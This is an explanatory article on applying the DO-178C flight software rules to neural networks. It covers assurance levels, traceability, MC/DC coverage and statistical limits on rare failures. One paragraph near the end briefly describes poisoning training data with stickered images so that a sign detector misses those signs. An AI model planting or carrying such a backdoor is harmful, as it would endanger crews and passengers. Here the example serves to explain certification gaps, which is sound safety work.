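# Can the rules for flight software be applied to learned models?

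## What flight software rules require and what each is for

Flight software is the onboard software that controls or navigates an aircraft or spacecraft, or warns its crew. Developers of civil aircraft normally write it to the DO-178C standard, which two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published around the start of 2012 (the European edition is numbered ED-12C). The standard covers how to plan the work, how to link requirements, code and tests, how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code, and who must check the result.

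A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote, as in ordinary software. Most learned models today are neural networks. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), engineers would like to use them on aircraft to spot debris on runways, avoid collisions, predict trajectories and even run the inner loop of flight control. DO-178C was published before neural networks were widely used and doesn't mention them. Whether its rules can still apply to learned models depends on what each rule is for.

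Aviation authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft or engine, and the manufacturer must show that the whole product meets the regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way of showing this for software, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows others. A developer who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

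### Assurance levels

Before the software exists, engineers work out what could go wrong with each function it will perform. The function might stop, give a wrong output, or act when not asked to. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that wrong or unrequested action is often more serious than losing the function. The severity of the worst outcome determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a claim that needs evidence, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements".

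| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Code structure that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew that can no longer cope reliably | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
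| D | Minor | – | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | – | 0 | None |

The failure rates are in Rushby's account, and the counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument behind the standard level by level. At level D, the developer shows that the software requirements agree with the system requirements and that the finished program meets them, even when it gets abnormal inputs. No objective at that level concerns the source code. Level C adds objectives for the detailed design and the source code, and requires every statement to run during testing. Level B adds a few technical objectives and requires thirteen more checks to be done "with independence" than level C does, which means that someone other than the item's developer performs them.

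Level A adds almost no requirements for the product itself. Holloway and Graydon found that it differs from level B only in the confidence it requires, through a stricter measure of testing and more independent checking. Rapita's figures are consistent with this, since level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 33 require independent checking, up from 21.

The levels correspond to failure rates, but the objectives are all about correctness, and a developer just meets more of them at the higher levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum. How much the extra objectives lower the failure rate is a separate question that requires probability theory and the service record.

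### Tracing one warning

An invented function, small enough to follow whole, shows the rules at work. It is a warning that sounds when an aircraft is about to land with its wheels up. Suppose that it sits at level A, so that every rule applies (a real one might well sit lower). The developers would write down a chain like this:

1. System requirement: the aircraft shall warn the crew if it comes low, set up for landing, without its landing gear down.
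2. High-level software requirement: the software shall sound the warning when altitude is below 500 feet AND the landing gear is not down AND the flaps are extended, and at no other time.
3. Low-level requirement: in every cycle, set `warn` to the logical AND of the three conditions.
4. Source code, in the language C, where `&&` means "and" and `!` means "not": `warn = (alt_ft < 500) && !gear_down && flaps_out;`
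5. Tests, each with an expected result that the tester worked out from the requirement.

Traceability means that the developers record the links in this chain in both directions. A reviewer can start from a system requirement and look for the code and tests for it, or start from a line of code and look for the requirement it serves. If the requirement mentions the flaps but the code omits them, the first search reveals the omission.

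A line of code can have a good reason to exist even if no system requirement mentions it. For example, gear sensors flicker, so a programmer may want to ignore any reading that lasts less than half a second. DO-178C calls the written reason for such a line a derived requirement. The developers must send it to the people doing the safety assessment, because half a second without a warning could matter close to the ground. Holloway and Graydon stress how much the standard depends on that separate assessment. Following DO-178C produces evidence that software meets its requirements. If 500 feet is too low to give the crew time to react, software that correctly implements 500 feet will still satisfy DO-178C, and only the safety assessment can catch the mistake.

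Suppose a programmer, tired of hearing the alarm in the laboratory, added one more line, `if (bench_mode) warn = 0;`, and forgot about it. The line works as intended in the laboratory, but it also silences the warning in an aircraft if a stray maintenance message sets `bench_mode`.

Backward tracing catches it, since no requirement mentions a bench mode. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code without a requirement is a certification finding even if it works correctly. If the reviewer misses it, the tests can still reveal it. They all come from the requirements, so none switches on `bench_mode`, and a tool that records which statements ran will mark `warn = 0` as never executed. Such a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the program's internal structure the tests have exercised.

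When tests leave a line of code unexecuted, engineers must find out why. NASA's software engineering handbook gives four possible reasons: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is dead and should be removed, or the code is meant for another configuration. The engineers may not just look at the line and write a test that runs it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that tests written from the code can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, and that their author will tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result. For the bench-mode line, an engineer working this way would write a test that checks that the warning goes silent, and the test would pass.

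### Four tests instead of eight

The gear warning has three conditions: altitude below 500 feet, gear not down, and flaps extended. Each can be true (T) or false (F), which makes eight combinations, each written as three letters in that order. How many of the eight does a tester need?

At level C, one test is enough, because any test runs the statement. Level B requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests, such as TTT (warning on) and FTT (warning off). But a program containing only `warn = (alt_ft < 500)` would pass both tests, and it would sound the alarm on every normal landing.

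Level A closes this gap with modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The definition has four parts. Tests must invoke every entry and exit point of the program; every decision must take all its possible outcomes; every condition in a decision must take all its possible outcomes; and the tests must show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome. The classic way to show independence is to change one condition, hold the others fixed, and see the outcome change. For the gear warning, four tests do it:

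| Test | Below 500 ft | Gear not down | Flaps extended | Warning | What it shows beside TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | T | T | T | On | – |
| FTT | F | T | T | Off | Altitude matters |
| TFT | T | F | T | Off | Gear matters |
| TTF | T | T | F | Off | Flaps matter |

The other four combinations (FFT, FTF, TFF and FFF) each have at least two false conditions. Flipping any one condition leaves the warning off, so these combinations can't show that a single condition affects the result. The remaining four tests catch mistakes such as a forgotten `!`, an "or" in place of an "and", or a missing condition.

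A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The saving is small with three conditions, but some decisions have many more. Hayhurst and colleagues give data on about 20,000 logical expressions from five level A systems on two aircraft models. About four fifths had a single condition, and two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

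NASA requires 100 per cent MC/DC for safety-critical software, with a formal waiver for any shortfall. Tests that achieve MC/DC can still miss errors. Suppose someone typed 5000 instead of 500 in the gear warning. Tests at 100 feet and 10,000 feet make the altitude condition true and false, as MC/DC requires, and both pass. Only a test near the boundary, which a tester would write from the requirement, catches the error. Whether tests achieve MC/DC can also depend on how the code is laid out. Hayhurst and colleagues give three tests that achieve it when a piece of logic is written on two lines but not when the same logic is written on one.

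### Checking by other people

A requirement that looks clear to its author can have two readings. For example, a requirement might call for a warning when the landing gear is "not down". Landing gear has several legs, and if the developer takes "not down" to mean that no leg is down, the code will give no warning when only the nose leg is stuck. The developer's own tests will all pass because they are based on the same assumption. Full tracing and full MC/DC would not catch the error.

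Independent verification is meant to catch this kind of error. Under DO-178C, verification is independent if the person who verifies an item did not develop it, even if the two share an office and a manager. NASA requires more independence for its most important missions. Its *SWE-141*, an entry in the same handbook, defines three kinds: the verifiers take no part in the development (technical), they answer to a separate chain of command and choose what to analyse and how (managerial), and the developing organisation doesn't control their budget (financial). The stated reason is that developers may have conflicts of interest, or biases they are unaware of, when they assess their own work.

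NASA has an organisation for this purpose in Fairmont, West Virginia. NASA set it up in 1993, following recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### A smaller language

Programmers write much critical code in C, which lets a program ask for more memory in mid-flight, call itself without limit, or jump from one place to another in ways that make its path hard to follow. DO-178C therefore has developers adopt a coding standard, which in practice means using only part of the language. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* ranks MISRA C and its C++ counterpart as the most popular choices. MISRA C began in the car industry and contains well over a hundred rules. Its 2004 edition prohibits recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through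 others) and any use of memory requested while the program is running.

In *The Power of Ten*, Holzmann writes from experience at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that programmers don't follow long rulebooks and that tools often can't check them. Holzmann instead proposed a set of ten rules, short enough to remember and strict enough to check mechanically. Three of them are enough to explain most of the idea.

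Every loop must have a fixed upper bound, and a checking tool must be able to prove the bound without running the program. If the gear warning averages the last eight altitude readings, the loop runs eight times, and an engineer can work out its longest possible running time. Recursion is banned, so no function can call itself, either directly or through other functions, and the deepest chain of calls is known in advance. The program may not request memory after it has started up. A program that stored altitude readings in an ever-growing list might run for hours on the ground and then run out of memory on final approach. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) likewise lists dynamic allocation among the features that lead to unpredictable execution.

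The rules support each other. With no recursion and no requests for memory after startup, a tool can calculate the most memory the program will ever use and prove that the computer has enough. Another of the ten rules requires daily checks with static analysers, which examine source code without running it, and allows no warnings. If an analyser flags correct code by mistake, the programmer must still rewrite the code until the warning disappears, because the aim is code that tools can analyse. JPL's later C coding standard for flight software cites both MISRA C and Holzmann's ten rules.

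### Purposes

Holzmann gives a reason for every rule, but DO-178C mostly does not. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found that neither the standard nor its supporting document explained why a given set of objectives should be enough.

It is worth writing down the purpose of each objective, because developers may propose an alternative method if they can show that it satisfies the objective's intent, and for a learned model they will often have to. Rushby uses MC/DC to show how easily a substitute can miss part of that intent. The obvious purpose of MC/DC is thorough testing. It also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because tests written from vague requirements would never reach all the branches, and it exposes code that no test can reach. A substitute that delivers only thorough testing would lose the other two benefits, and the loss might go unnoticed.

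- Traceability finds missing functions, by exposing requirements that have no code or test behind them.
- Structural coverage finds unintended behaviour, by exposing code that no test based on a requirement ever reaches.
- Independent verification catches blind spots that developers would otherwise carry over from their code into their tests.
- A language subset makes code analysable, so that tools can prove limits on time and memory which testing could only sample.

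These purposes overlap somewhat, since backward tracing also finds unintended behaviour. Only structural coverage has a purpose that is close to official. The committee's own supporting document, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, gives the absence of unintended functions as one aim of structural coverage. A learned model might satisfy a rule's wording but miss its purpose, or fail the wording but serve the purpose in another way.

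### How a neural network is trained and run

A neural network consists of many small arithmetic units in layers, each layer feeding the next. A common type is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with one more number called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

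The biases come out of training in the same way as the weights, and people usually say "weights" for both.

A single such unit can implement the gear warning. Its three inputs are 1 when the aircraft is below 500 feet, when the gear is not down and when the flaps are extended, and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds when the output is above zero. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the bias is −2. When all three conditions hold, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the alarm sounds. When only two hold, the sum is 0 and the alarm stays silent. If the bias is changed to −1, with no change to any line of the program, the alarm sounds whenever any two conditions hold, for instance on a normal landing with the gear down.

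Training, rather than a person, sets the weights of a real network, through repeated small corrections. Suppose the unit starts with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. The first training example is an aircraft that is low, with the gear not down and the flaps retracted, so the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, and the right answer is 0. The unit gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the squared error is 1. The training algorithm then calculates how steeply the error would rise with each weight and with the bias. The slope is 2 for the first two weights and the bias, and 0 for the flaps weight, because its input was 0. The algorithm subtracts a small fraction of each slope, say a tenth, from the corresponding weight or bias. The weights become 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and the bias becomes −1.2. The same example now gives 0.4, which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.16.

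Training a real network means doing this with a great many examples, usually going through them several times, and adjusting thousands to billions of weights. Developers hold back some examples and use them afterwards to measure how well the network performs on inputs it was not trained on. They then usually freeze the weights. Running the frozen network on new inputs is called inference, and it consists only of the arithmetic above, repeated for each layer. Some systems continue to adjust their weights in operation, but Dmitriev and colleagues leave those aside as an added complexity.

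The inference program clearly corresponds to code. It is a short set of loops that multiply, add and compare with zero, and a programmer can write it in a restricted part of C with a fixed bound on every loop. But much the same program would run a network that spots runway debris and one that predicts trajectories. The two differ largely in their weights, which no programmer chose. A reviewer can find the 500-foot threshold in the code of the hand-written warning. In a network trained on raw altitude readings, the threshold might be spread over the weights of dozens of units, and might be 480 feet with one flap setting and 530 with another. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map such weights to particular functions of the model.

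Researchers disagree about which heading of DO-178C a model's weights belong under. Zietsman counts the training process and the weights as source code. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, from which a programmer then writes ordinary code. This suits their purpose because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. The standard also has a heading for data files that change what a program does without changing the program itself. Weights seem to fit that description exactly, but a developer who uses this heading must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues judge impossible for a large network.

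## What testing and process rules can show about rare failures

The tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, means one failure in a billion hours. An engineer might hope to demonstrate it by running the software for long enough and counting failures. If failures come at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹, the test must be so long that software failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

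e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

The required testing would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, if the software never failed. With one failure, it would take about 4.7 billion hours. If programmers then fixed the fault, the count should start again, because the program would be different. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, or 3 per cent of the time required with no failures.

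### Attempts to get round the number

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the alternatives and concluded that none works. One is to record the times between failures as programmers fix successive faults, fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. But the faults that matter at 10⁻⁹ show up least often, and the curve contains no data on them until somebody has waited long enough to see them. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program. If each version fails once in a thousand hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But showing that the failures are independent to this degree requires watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing for 10⁻⁹ directly.

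Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a successful test. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next thousand is therefore one half, but the chance of surviving the fleet's 90 million hours is only about 1 in 90,000. Any much greater confidence must come from something other than the test.

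Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. Three billion hours of testing would take 3.4 years on 100,000 computers, and less if the simulation runs faster than real time. The harder problem now is making the simulator produce each rare combination of weather, sensor faults and crew actions about as often as it occurs in reality. Nobody can check how often these combinations occur at the level of one in a billion hours either.

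### Process in place of measurement

Aviation authorities don't require a measured failure rate for software. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that safety engineers give hardware a numerical failure budget but give software only an assurance level, because the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. For level A software, they accept compliance with the guidelines' objectives in place of evidence for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

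*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites Rushby as saying that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even 90 million hours without a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, some thirty times the target. Pooling the hours of many programs gives a tighter limit only if the programs are alike. There is also no comparison group, since nobody has flown a fleet of airliners on software written without such rules. The tolerable failure rate at level A is 10,000 times lower than at level C, but no data show that level A's nine additional objectives reduce failures by that much.

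Rushby has an explanation for this conundrum, which uses an idea that goes back to Littlewood. Software doesn't wear out, so a program may contain no dangerous fault at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously. Let P be the probability that it has no such fault, and p its hourly failure rate if it does have one. Then:

chance of n hours without failure = P + (1 − P)(1 − p)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the hours accumulate. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a 91 per cent chance of no failure in the fleet's 90 million hours. An assessor who is 91 per cent sure that the software has no dangerous fault can claim at least that chance without measuring any rate. On this view, the extra objectives at higher levels raise P. That would fit Holloway and Graydon's finding that level A differs from level B only in the confidence it requires.

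P is still a matter of judgement, and Rushby doubts that the standard deserves all the credit for the record. Some may belong to the industry's safety culture and its habit of changing proven designs slowly. If so, a company that met every objective but lacked the culture and experience might not get the same results.

### Software that did what was specified

P also depends on what counts as a fault. A program can meet its requirements and still destroy the vehicle.

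On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and motion. One routine was useful only before lift-off, but an old Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for some 40 seconds afterwards. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a moment earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

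The original engineers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven vulnerable conversions. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because those values could not get too large on Ariane 4. The requirements for the reused software did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so tests based on them could not have exposed the problem.

MCAS, a Boeing 737 MAX function, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly and the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software responded to those readings as Boeing had specified. The error was in the safety assessment. Boeing had rated unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, assuming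 that pilots would promptly recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other cockpit alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

These two crashes count against the record that Levy and Perl cite only if a wrong requirement is considered a software failure. Under DO-178C it isn't, because requirements are judged in the separate safety assessment.

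### Error rates per decision

Rushby's explanation doesn't apply to most learned models. It assumes the software might have no dangerous fault, but the developers of an object-recognition network know that it will misread some images. Unless a mathematical proof covers every input, someone has to measure how often the network fails.

The measurement can be feasible because the tolerable error rate per decision is often far higher than 10⁻⁹. If a model makes no errors on n independent samples, its true error rate p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05, as in the calculation for flight hours. To support a claim that the error rate is below 10⁻³, a developer needs about 3,000 independent samples without an error.

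A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but they are not 3,000 independent samples. As Pai points out, a typical image network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images, so its answer depends only on the current image. Successive images are nearly the same, and so are the answers. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide the sign in the next.

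Survey statisticians correct for such clusters. If the n images come in groups of m, and the correlation between errors within a group is ρ, they count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent images. Suppose the 3,000 images show 250 signs, with 12 images of each, and the correlation is 0.9. They then count as about 275 independent images, so the rule of three supports an upper bound on the error rate of only about 1 in 90.

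### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai calculates how accurate a model has to be in a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image. The pilots are supposed to see the sign anyway, so the safety assessment rates a wrong or missing warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. After dividing this limit among the possible causes and allowing for the number of signs on a typical flight, Pai gets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missing the sign during one taxi operation.

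The system gets 12 images in which to find the sign, and it confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same independent chance p of a miss, the binomial formula gives:

chance of failure = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

With p = 0.1 this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit, and it reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most one image in ten. Many networks could do that, so an apparently strict safety target requires only modest performance from the model.

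The modest requirement for single images assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next, which Pai acknowledges they are not. In the worst case, the network either detects a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The system then fails on one sign in ten, 500 times the limit, even though the network still meets its requirement for single images. Pai replies that independence helps only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them all, including the limit for the whole taxi operation, with realistically correlated data. This is fair, but it brings back the need for extensive testing. By the rule of three, directly showing that the system meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign without a failure.

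Pai also assumes a working camera, no objects that resemble the sign, and stable operating conditions. The analysis leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too lenient.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory has tools, called generalisation bounds, that limit how far a model's error on new inputs can exceed its error on the data it has already seen. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of university lecture notes, gives a classical one. Let H be the set of all models that training could have produced, and let N be the number of independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies:

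|true error − training error| ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

Suppose an image network has 1.5 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, and is trained on 60,000 images. The weights take up 48 million bits, so the set H of possible networks has 2 to the power of 48 million members, and ln|H| is about 33 million. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is about 16.7. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so this bound gives the developer no information. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 167 billion independent images.

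The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network in H, including very bad ones. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues showing that image networks can memorise a whole training set even when the labels are random. Such a network has almost no training error but does no better than guessing on new images. A guarantee that covers every network of the same design has to allow for that outcome, although training on correct labels usually produces a much better network.

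A held-out test set avoids this problem. *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes guarantees based on held-out data as "non-vacuous and numerically-tight". If the developer fixes the network before looking at the test images, H contains a single model, and with 10,000 test images the same formula gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. If the developer instead tests 100 networks on those images and keeps the best, |H| is 100 and the margin widens to about 2 points. Even with a single model, a margin of 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent confidence takes about 265 million test samples.

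### What European regulators found

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, studied neural networks in two projects called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks). They developed the concept of learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in data and training and that the model performs as required on new inputs. In slides on the first project, EASA called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance.

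Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis later tried to obtain such guarantees in MLEAP, a project for EASA. They used bounds on the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. They trained six networks, with about 0.6 to 22 million weights, to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes. They measured error with a loss that equals 2.3 when a model gives all ten classes equal probability. For properly trained networks, the loss on new images differed from the loss on the training images by at most 0.4. The bounds on this difference, calculated from the trained networks, ranged from 1.2 to 147.

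The team then cut one network to about 425,000 weights, which lowered one of the bounds to 0.8 and accuracy on the test images from 91 to 89 per cent. Adding the training loss to this bound guaranteed a true loss below about 1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 37 per cent. The bounds were also an unreliable guide to design. In one family of networks, the version with the fewest layers had the best bounds, but one with eleven layers had the best validation results.

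The team concluded that it could not use the bounds to guarantee acceptable performance on new data, and that developers must rely on "a bundle of clues". In *MLEAP*, the report's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues are somewhat more positive about the project's aviation examples, where the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Even a tight bound would limit only the average error. A model with a low average error could still fail consistently in a small part of its operating range, and an aircraft might stay in that part for a whole approach.

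### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose to certify models by sampling, without looking inside them. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the model must tolerate, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer would then take an image, disturb it at random many times, and record the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the developer can calculate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a chosen threshold. Averaging this probability over many images gives a failure rate for a whole category, such as pedestrians.

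The method is fast, and it is accurate where researchers have been able to check it. On small collision-avoidance networks, it came within 1 per cent of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. In a test of a language model on text with typing errors, the method estimated the model's robustness at 94.44 per cent, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent.

Levy and Perl want to use it for a limit of 10⁻⁹, however, and those two percentages differ by more than a million times that. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand scores can show that the middle of the curve looks normal, but almost none of them will fall that far out, so the result depends on an extrapolation that nobody has checked. Levy and Perl also use Hoeffding's inequality, which underlies the classical bound above, to calculate the final margin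 of error. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second.

They acknowledge that the guarantee fails when the scores are not normal, as often happened with the typing errors, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region where the model fails badly. Their main example, an emergency brake for cars, is a proof of concept, and they leave certifying a real system to future work. The method seems better suited to failure limits like Pai's one image in ten than to 10⁻⁹.

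### When operation differs from the test

All of these calculations assume that the inputs in operation resemble those in the test. Suppose a network misses one sign in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in heavy snow. If a thousandth of the test encounters are in heavy snow, the overall miss rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which meets Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. At an airport where it snows heavily a tenth of the time, the rate is about 5 × 10⁻³, or 25 times the limit. A larger test set with the same share of snow would not reveal the problem.

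Even small differences between training and test data can worsen a model's performance. In one EASA experiment, the MLEAP team enlarged its training set of clothing pictures with copies shifted slightly or rotated by up to 10 degrees. The loss on ordinary test pictures fell until the training set reached about 100,000 pictures, then rose. The team attributed the rise to the training set no longer representing the test set.

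Pai expects the miss rate to change if conditions drift, and Levy and Perl consider a certificate void once conditions move materially outside the tested range. Developers therefore have to describe the intended operating conditions in detail, collect data in the right proportions, and notice when an aircraft leaves those conditions. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data, and they discuss this check together with monitoring the model while it runs.

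## Tracing requirements into a trained network

Describing the operating conditions and collecting data to match them is also the usual proposal for replacing traceability. The argument that traceability needs replacing comes mainly from gap analyses, in which engineers go through an existing standard and list the objectives that a learned model could not meet.

An early study of this kind, *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), came from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University. A team from eight aerospace companies, the FAA and NASA reviewed more than 150 papers and sketched a development process for learned models. The team concluded that such a model may be unable to meet DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification. An engineer can read every weight in a network without learning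 what anyone intended the network to do.

EUROCAE and another standards body, SAE International, then compared machine learning with the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. Their joint committee had more than 500 engineers, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). Both bodies published the result, known as the Statement of Concerns, in 2021. SAE International issued it as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. The FAA and EASA have both endorsed the concerns in the two studies, according to *Finding Common Ground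 for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer).

A gap analysis is good evidence that an objective has lost its meaning. If an objective requires a link between a detailed requirement and a piece of source code, and a network has neither, the problem is clear without an experiment. But a gap analysis can't show that a replacement objective works, because it doesn't involve building a model and counting the errors that the replacement misses. The AVSI team deliberately avoided looking closely at particular models.

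The size of the gap also depends on the assurance level, with problems starting at level C. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes software at the lower level D as a black box that developers test against its requirements.

### Where the chain breaks

The developers of the landing gear warning could write down everything their code had to do, but nobody can do this for a network that finds "No Entry" signs in camera images. It is easy to specify the sign's shape, colours and size, but hard to specify how it looks through a wet lens at dusk, half hidden by a fuel truck. Redman and colleagues raise the same problem for recognising a pedestrian or a car. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that where an application needs a neural network, engineers typically can't refine its requirements into low-level ones at all. Even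 a careful description might focus on the wrong things, because changes to an image that people can't see sometimes change a network's output.

Even if someone managed to write the detailed requirements, a reviewer would have nothing to link them to. Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, argues that neither a network's layers, neurons and weights nor the lines of code that run it are design choices that engineers can trace to specific requirements. A programmer did choose the code, but the same few lines serve every function of the network.

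A link between a requirement and its implementation is useful only if its absence can reveal a mistake. A reviewer could correctly link the requirement "detect the sign" to the whole network, since DO-178C doesn't demand one line of code per requirement. But that link would be just as correct if the network missed every sign at night, so it wouldn't help the reviewer find that failure.

Traceability objectives are irrelevant to a trained model itself, but they still matter for the work around it. System engineers can trace the need for a sign detector to a hazard, and a programmer can trace each line of the inference program to a description of the network it has to run. Cofer's conclusion that these objectives are irrelevant to machine learning is therefore too strong, and Cofer leaves most of the process on either side of the model unchanged in the slides.

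Tracing can also reveal unintended behaviour in ordinary software, where it belongs to some identifiable feature, such as a line of code. The talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* points out that in a learned model, such behaviour may emerge from the training data. Suppose a saboteur adds a few hundred pictures of signs with yellow stickers to the training data, all labelled "no sign". The trained network may then fail to detect any sign with a yellow sticker. Like the forgotten `bench_mode` line, this behaviour meets no requirement, but it is spread over weights that also do useful work. A reviewer therefore can't find it by looking for code without a requirement, and a programmer can't delete it.

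Redman and colleagues consider a reverse trace, from a network back to its requirements, impossible where engineers can't analyse the weights. They do liken pruning, in which developers delete the weights that contribute least to the outputs, to removing dead code. Developers can often prune more than 90 per cent of a network with little effect on its performance. However, pruning doesn't test whether anyone wanted a weight's contribution, so if a network relies on something irrelevant in most of its decisions, pruning will leave that in place.

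### Tracing the data instead

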